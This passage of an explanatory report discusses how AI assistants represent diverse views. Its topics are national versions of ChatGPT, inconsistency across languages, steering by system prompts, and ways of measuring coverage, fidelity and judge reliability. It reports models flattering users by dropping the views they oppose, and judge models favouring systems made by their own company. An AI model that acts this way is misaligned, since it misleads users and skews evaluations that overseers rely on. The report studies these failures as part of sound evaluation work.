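UAE residents would keep the global version of ChatGPT, changed only where Emirati law prohibits certain content. OpenAI planned to tell users when they met such a restriction. In Albergotti's example, someone who asks about gay rights in a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content might see a message that the request breaks the law. The global version matters a good deal in the UAE because, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, the country will be the first to enable ChatGPT nationwide.

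A political line is a perspective, and here a government would choose it on the user's behalf. OpenAI's promise not to change the balance of facts may not prevent this, because it covers products that the company offers directly to consumers. The 2025 Spec encourages outside developers, and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts, to honour the same principles but doesn't require them to. The promise could well not cover a version built for a government.

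OpenAI applies other rules to every deployment, including those for governments. It forbids using its models for mass surveillance, targeted or large-scale manipulation, or eroding participation in civic processes. A chatbot would hardly break these rules by referring to the ruling family respectfully, but it arguably would by telling residents that nobody opposes the government's policies. Much would depend on how the chatbot handled cases between these two, and on whether anyone outside the project could inspect its answers.

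By November 2026, OpenAI was offering customers what it calls UAE inference residency, which determines where a model runs. According to its notes in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), organisations using this option would keep an older model, GPT-5.6 Terra, for the time being because the newer GPT-6.1 Terra didn't support it. This affects where the data goes and which model answers, and isn't evidence of a political line. But two offices of one company could get answers from different models, which is a less obvious kind of inconsistency.

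### National choice and individual rights

The case for national versions starts with the need for somebody to choose the defaults. OpenAI points out that only a few countries can develop the most advanced models, and governments have told the company they want more than a translated product. Without local versions, people in most of the world use assistants whose defaults came from American companies and largely American text. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that half of the responses to questions in other languages gave US answers. A country that sets its own school curriculum and medical guidelines can reasonably ask for assistants that follow them.

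If OpenAI refuses to give a government a tuned version, the government could adapt a model with downloadable weights instead, and it wouldn't have to accept limits on manipulation or promise notices.

However, a national government is not the same as the people who live under it. Computer Weekly reports that the campaign group Freedom House has ranked the UAE among the worst countries for political rights and civil liberties. Where people can't vote a government out, its preferred political line is weak evidence of what they believe. Even in a democracy, the majority has no right to decide which arguments the minority may read. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025), a survey of more than 1,000 people, opens with the principle that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. That is an equally good argument against leaving the choice to OpenAI or to a government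 ministry.

The two sets of arguments are strongest for different content, so they conflict less than they seem to. A government can speak for its country on official place names, the curriculum or how to renew a passport. It has a much weaker claim to decide how an assistant describes the government's critics. Who uses the assistant also matters. A ministry, like a company, can reasonably want its staff to draft letters in line with policy, but a resident who asks the ministry's chatbot about her rights needs an accurate answer.

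If the global version stays available, residents can switch to it, provided they know that the two versions differ. Albergotti adds that models small enough to run on a phone will be harder for governments to control than social media. But most people will use whatever their school or employer provides. A national version should therefore name whoever chose its defaults and link to the global one.

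### The same question in eight languages

An assistant can treat users differently even when nobody has planned separate national versions. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, compared models' responses to the same government actions in different languages. They used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, with six scenarios for each of 24 articles of the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The six cover a minor and a severe restriction in each of three settings, which are normal times, civil unrest and the aftermath of a natural disaster. They then used Google Translate to translate the scenarios into seven other languages.

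Eleven models wrote a paragraph on each scenario, and GPT-4.1 scored each paragraph from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). Most models endorsed the restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. Some older models varied widely between languages. For example, GPT-3.5 averaged 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The language belongs in $u$, as defined above, because it doesn't affect whether a government should close the schools.

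The study doesn't establish the right score. Ordering people out of a flooded valley limits their freedom of movement, and few would object. Models did endorse more restrictions after natural disasters than during unrest, as many people would. Four people who rated 20 of the scenarios were less willing to accept restrictions than most of the models, but four raters are too few to set a standard. The inconsistency between languages is a clearer fault, since at least one of two conflicting verdicts on the same scenario must be wrong. Some of that inconsistency may come from the translation, which the team checked by translating the scenarios back into English. The result for Zulu is the least certain.

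Samway and colleagues then tried to steer the models with two system prompts, one telling the model it was a staunch defender of individual rights and the other telling it that it was a staunch defender of government authority. In English, the average gap between the two was 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Google's Gemma 3 27B averaged 2.27 with no system prompt, one of the lowest scores, but came close to 5 with the government authority prompt. A model's good default behaviour is therefore little protection against a system prompt that steers it the other way.

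A model that argues for government authority when told to is only following instructions, and a student preparing for a debate would want it to. This becomes dangerous when someone else wrote the instruction and the user can't see it, as could happen with a national version of the model.

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted steering the most. When told to defend government authority, it still averaged only 2.4, between conditional rejection and neutral. Across English, Romanian and Chinese, the models generally shifted most in English, but Claude shifted least in English. Samway and colleagues suggest that its English safety training may not carry over fully to other languages, though they didn't test this. A company that checked Claude only in English would overestimate how well it resists such prompts in other languages.

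All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent. A small amount of content, such as safety warnings and legal rights, must never differ between users. Designers can have people write this text once, have professionals translate it, and have the assistant insert it rather than generate it.

### Adapting to a user or agreeing with her

A user's opinions can also change what a model tells her. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) presents PluralEval, a method that splits a crowd's written responses to a subjective question into non-overlapping claims and checks how many of them a model's answer covers. When the user's belief was revealed to the models, their answers covered systematically fewer of the crowd's claims. The team calls this a collapse of pluralism through sycophancy.

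Let $C(x)$ be an answer's coverage when the user only asks the question, and $C(x, b)$ its coverage when she also states a belief $b$. The loss is

$$\Delta = C(x) - C(x, b).$$

Suppose an answer about car-free streets normally covers all three positions from the start of the report. When a user adds that she thinks the scheme will ruin local shops, the answer covers only the case for keeping current access. Coverage falls from 1 to 1/3, a loss of 0.67.

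An assistant can leave out a view without being sycophantic. The user who worries about shops already knows one side, so the assistant might discuss only the other two. Coverage would fall to 2/3, but the answer would challenge her more than the full list did. A designer therefore has to check which views are missing as well as how many. If they are mostly views the user disagrees with, the assistant is flattering her.

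It also helps to separate the kinds of information a user can give, because each justifies a different change:

| What the user adds | A reasonable adaptation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| A circumstance: "I use a wheelchair" | Explaining how each option would affect access | Assuming she opposes the scheme and arguing against it |
| A belief: "I think it will ruin the shops" | Starting with the evidence on shops | Leaving out evidence that shops gained |
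| A factual claim: "Shops lost half their trade" | Checking the figure | Building the answer on it unchecked |
| A request: "Write the case against it" | Writing one side | Inventing facts to make it stronger |

Users often state a circumstance and a belief together, as in "As a shopkeeper, I know this will ruin us." The assistant should take into account that the user is a shopkeeper without assuming that the prediction is true. Factual claims have caused enough trouble that OpenAI revised the Model Spec in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its release notes.

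Assistants should adapt their tone to cultural differences in politeness, but this is easy to confuse with sycophancy. If two people show an assistant the same business plan, and the plan will lose money, the assistant can be blunt with one and gentle with the other as long as both learn that it will lose money. OpenAI similarly asks its models to follow norms of politeness but not to tell white lies that go against the user's interests.

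Companies don't always apply such corrections to everyone at once. On the day it published the new Spec, OpenAI also made GPT-6 in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for people on the free and cheapest plans, according to Releasebot. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans did not change. The difference does little harm if the praise is only a matter of style, but if praise replaces criticism, two people with the same bad business plan could get different verdicts because they pay for different subscriptions.

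Memory makes the distinction harder to maintain, because a belief can affect answers long after the user mentioned it. An assistant may have stored that a user likes short answers and that she opposes the traffic scheme. It should keep every reply short, but ignore her opposition when she asks six months later whether the scheme has reduced accidents.

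## Testing the finished system

Suppose a company says its assistant gives fair answers about car-free streets. Nobody can check this until the company explains what the assistant should do and whose views it should reflect. An answer that covers every opinion among a city's drivers may still leave out the views of its wheelchair users. Wu and Bodhwani, who surveyed 70 works available by 14 October 2026, argue that every claim of pluralism needs a stated aim and a stated group of people whose judgements define success.

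The aim can be Overton, steerable or distributional pluralism. The group can be a whole population, the people of a country or region, or a subgroup such as people over 65. An individual user doesn't count as a group here, because predicting one shopkeeper's opinion correctly doesn't show that an assistant represents the disagreements among shopkeepers.

This framework suits contested questions. For an ambiguous request such as "clean up my desktop", only the person who made it can say whether the assistant interpreted it correctly.

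### Coverage and validity

The test for Overton pluralism combines coverage and validity. Coverage is the share of the group's views that the response includes, and validity is the share of the response's views that people in the group support. They are the same measures as the recall and precision from the start of the report.

Suppose parents at a school hold five views on phones: ban them all day, ban them in lessons, let teachers decide, let parents decide, or have no rule. The assistant presents an all-day ban, a ban in lessons, locking phones away until home time, and a national ban for under-18s. The third repeats the first, so the assistant has presented three different views. Parents hold the first two, but none supports the national ban. Coverage is the share of the parents' five views that the assistant presented, 2/5 or 0.40. Validity is the share of the assistant's three views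 that parents hold, 2/3 or about 0.67.

Counting the repeat as a separate supported view would have raised validity to 3/4. An answer with all five supported views and five invented ones would have perfect coverage but a validity of 1/2.

*Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) reports a similar trade-off in creative tasks, such as thinking of new uses for a common object. A person's answer counted as covered if one of the model's answers was close enough in meaning. In the new-uses task, raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, increased the average coverage of five models from 0.21 to 0.50, while the paper's equivalent of validity fell from 0.97 to 0.92.

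A second group of people, also tested against the first, covered 0.89 of the first group's answers and had a validity of 0.90, so even people don't score 1. These scores describe large batches of short answers, so they don't apply to a single response about school phones. But a second group's scores can give a designer a more realistic target than a perfect score.

### Fidelity to a perspective

An assistant told to answer from a group's perspective can change its answer a great deal and still get the group wrong. Wu and Bodhwani's test for steerable pluralism therefore measures whether the instruction brings the model closer to real people:

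$$\text{Improvement} = D(\text{before}, \text{group}) - D(\text{after}, \text{group})$$

Here "group" is how often real people in the group give each answer, while "before" and "after" are how often the model gives each answer without and with the instruction. $D$ is a measure of distance. One common choice is total variation, the share of answers that would have to change for two distributions to match:

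$$\text{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_y |P(y) - Q(y)|$$

This invented example compares two models that start from the same answers:

| | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | Keep current access | Distance from the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with limited mobility | 20% | 60% | 20% | – |
| Either model, no instruction | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.3 |
| Model A, told to answer as the group | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.1 |
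| Model B, told to answer as the group | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |

Model A scores $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$, and Model B scores $0.3 - 0.6 = -0.3$. The instruction affected Model B more but pushed it towards a stereotype.

Wu and Bodhwani recommend rewording the instruction to see whether the improvement lasts, and including questions that different groups answer in nearly the same way. If people with limited mobility feel the same as everyone else about litter, the instruction shouldn't change the model's answers about it. When an instruction names a role or value that no survey covers, a designer could, for example, ask shopkeepers whether they would make the case written "as a shopkeeper".

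### Matching frequencies

For distributional pluralism, the test is the distance between the model's frequencies and those of the chosen group. For Wu and Bodhwani's model that swaps the preferences of two equal groups, mentioned at the start of the report, the distances are:

| | People who choose A | Model's answers that choose A | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Second group | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
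| Both together | 50% | 50% | 0 |

For the first group, the distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(|0.8-0.2| + |0.2-0.8|) = 0.6$. The errors cancel out in the total, so a company that reported only the bottom row could claim a perfect match.

That example is hypothetical, but Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, found a related problem in real models. They compared three ways of having models imitate survey respondents from several countries. Giving the model detailed profiles of invented people usually brought its answers closest to each country's real answers. But it also shrank the differences between countries to between 14 and 59 per cent of their real size, possibly because the profiles drew on the same list of traits for every country. Naming only the country exaggerated the differences to between 184 and 501 per cent of their real size.

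Their measure captures the size of the differences but not their direction. The reversed model described above would score a perfect 100 per cent, so a designer still needs the distance for each group.

A model can also omit an answer entirely and still have a small distance. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a subgroup that splits 70, 20 and 10 per cent between three answers, and a model that splits 70, 30 and 0. The distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. A model that split 60, 30 and 10 would have the same distance and still give all three answers.

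Researchers can obtain the model's frequencies by sampling many answers, reading the probabilities the model assigns to each option, or asking it to estimate the percentages. Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating these methods as interchangeable.

### Gaps in the research

The survey's 38 pairings of an aim with an actual group of people are spread unevenly:

| Aim | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup |
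|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 |

Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible work that tested whether a model covers the range of views within a subgroup, or within a particular country compared with other countries. This collection therefore has no ready-made test for a designer who wants to claim that an assistant covers the views of Kenyans or wheelchair users. Wu and Bodhwani propose building one by asking several well-sampled groups the same contested question and recording which views each group considers defensible.

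The zeros mean only that the survey found nothing that met its rules. One person classified each work, and some decisions were close. For example, Yang and colleagues call their study distributional, but the survey counts it as Overton because it measures coverage rather than frequency. The empty steerable cell is less informative than the other two because many studies steer a model towards a general perspective without naming a population.

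### Can another model do the marking?

These tests can require people to read thousands of answers, so researchers often use a language model as the judge. Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the coverage scores given by their judge and by people. In CCBench, the test of health advice, Varadarajan and colleagues found that their judge agreed with one annotator 64 per cent of the time and with another 62 per cent.

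A rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ordering of models matches people's, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, while the CCBench figures measure how often the judge reaches the same verdict as a person. A judge that is often wrong about individual answers can still rank models correctly, because its errors partly cancel out over many answers.

Suppose one assistant gives acceptable answers 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent, and the judge gets 36 per cent of its verdicts wrong at random. The first assistant will score about 53 per cent and the second about 47. The assistants are still ranked in the right order, but the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to about 6.

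Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, calculated both kinds of figure for the same judges. Five models compared pairs of answers from nine AI systems in 4,000 cases where a user had already voted for one answer. The middle column uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Judge | Agreement with individual votes | Rank correlation with people |
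|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The best judge agreed only weakly with individual votes but ranked the systems almost exactly as people did. Each vote was one user's opinion, which may explain some of the weak agreement. The table also shows that a good ranking from one judge does not guarantee a good ranking from another.

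Poole-Dayan and colleagues' correlation of 0.88 is less reassuring than it looks, partly because it covers only the 15 political questions. The team replaced people's ratings with the judge's predictions for one model at a time and then ranked all eight models again, so the other seven always kept their human ratings. Ranking all eight by the judge's scores gives a correlation with people's ranking of only about 0.26, mainly because the judge ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first and people ranked it seventh. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.68. The judge's predictions of individual ratings had a correlation of 0.66 with the real ones, barely better than the 0.64 from averaging the same person's ratings of the other seven responses.

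Developers can still use the judge to choose which of many versions to test with people, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend, but it can't show that a new model represents people well.

The CCBench figures come from a check of 50 responses, on which the two annotators agreed 74 per cent of the time. The judge therefore did worse than a second person would have, but it can still support a comparison where the gap is large, such as the one between norms that users avoid and norms they follow. It isn't reliable enough to settle whether a particular answer suits a particular patient. Small differences between models are also doubtful, because GPT-5.2 wrote the checklists, marked the answers and was one of the models tested. Han and Kim found that three of their five judges favoured systems made by the same company as the judge.

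Agreement also depends on which people the judge has to match. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports 66 to 96 per cent agreement with experts across 13 studies. In one study, a judge matched at least one expert 83 per cent of the time but the majority only 51 per cent.

Adding a second judge does not remove the need to check the first one against people. Han and Kim examined 23 pairs of systems where people had a clear favourite. The judges Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on all 23 pairs, but both were wrong on the same pair. Luna reached a conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on 7 of them. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree removed most of Luna's mistakes, but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs.

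### A test plan

Matching a survey doesn't show whether users can find another reading, redirect an answer or correct a wrong assumption. To test that, a designer can randomly assign half the participants to the open-interpretation design and half to a single-answer version of the same assistant. Both versions should use the same model and equally well-tuned prompts. Simulated users can help choose which versions to test, but the final comparison needs human participants.

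Participants should bring their own requests. Each person writes down what she meant after typing a request but before seeing the reply. If she wrote it down before typing, she might word the request more clearly than usual. The mix of clear, ambiguous and contested requests should match what real users send, because a test made up entirely of ambiguous requests can't show whether the assistant asks needless questions.

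| Measure | What to record in both versions | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often people end up with the right answer for what they meant | Wrong guesses, and lists in which people pick the wrong answer |
| Coverage and validity | Supported and unsupported views in answers to contested questions | Missing views and invented ones |
| Turns | Messages needed to get a usable answer, with clear requests counted separately | Needless or repeated questions |
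| Reading time | Seconds spent on each answer, and the share of planted errors that people notice | Clutter if time rises, and careless acceptance if people notice fewer errors |
| Consistency across paraphrases | Answers to several wordings of one request | A reading that depends on phrasing |
| Consistency across languages | Answers to one question in several languages, with the user's country stated | Facts that change with the language |
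| Effect of a stated belief | Views covered with and without the user's opinion in the prompt | Sycophancy |
| Results by group | All of the above for each group, with its size | An average gain that hides a loss for some users |

A short reading time may mean that an answer is clear or that people have stopped checking it. Zheng and colleagues found that the people in the smart-lock study who checked less after answering questions did not trust the assistant more in general. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have missed the problem.

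Planted errors have to be noticeable. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted an answer that broke a stated requirement, but only one spotted a factual error, so the team planted only answers that broke requirements in the main study. The instructions never mentioned errors, because mentioning them would have made people unusually careful.

Consistency needs to be considered alongside accuracy, since a single-answer design that always picks the same wrong reading is perfectly consistent. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) points out that a model can also have the same accuracy in two languages but answer inconsistently between them. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly in each language but fails on entirely different ones, it is right in both languages on only 20.

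As a system becomes more accurate, it also tends to become more consistent, simply because correct answers agree. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) separates accuracy from consistency by sorting pairs of answers into three groups (both right, one right, both wrong) and comparing consistency within each group.

Some answers should change with the user's context, so the test should include questions that check whether they do. If a user says she is in London, the assistant should give her 999 for an ambulance whether she asks in English or Polish. If she says she is in Chicago, it should give her 911 in both languages. An assistant that always answers 911 would pass a test of consistency across languages while giving the user in London the wrong number. *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models* (2026)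 discusses a related risk, that training a model to be more consistent could suppress differences that suit the user's culture. For medical questions, *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* notes that researchers have mostly assumed, without proof, that the answer should be the same in every language.

Breaking results down by group can change whether a design seems worthwhile. Suppose 900 participants share the majority's usual meaning and 100 don't. With the single-answer version, 92 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second get the right answer. With the open version, the figures are 90 and 80 per cent. The smaller group gains 30 points, but overall accuracy rises only from 87.8 to 89 per cent, which on its own might not seem worth the extra reading.

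Small groups also make results less certain. A measured accuracy of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way for a group of 100, and about 20 for a group of 25. Splitting participants by country, age and religion at once can create groups so small that the differences between them are due only to chance. The designer should choose the groups in advance and recruit enough people for each.

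It also helps to decide in advance what will count as success. Han and Kim registered their predictions before collecting their main results. They predicted that rankings would mostly stay the same with a different judge, and then had to report that this prediction had failed. A designer can likewise write down how much extra time would be acceptable for a given gain in accuracy, and how large a loss for any one group would rule out the design.
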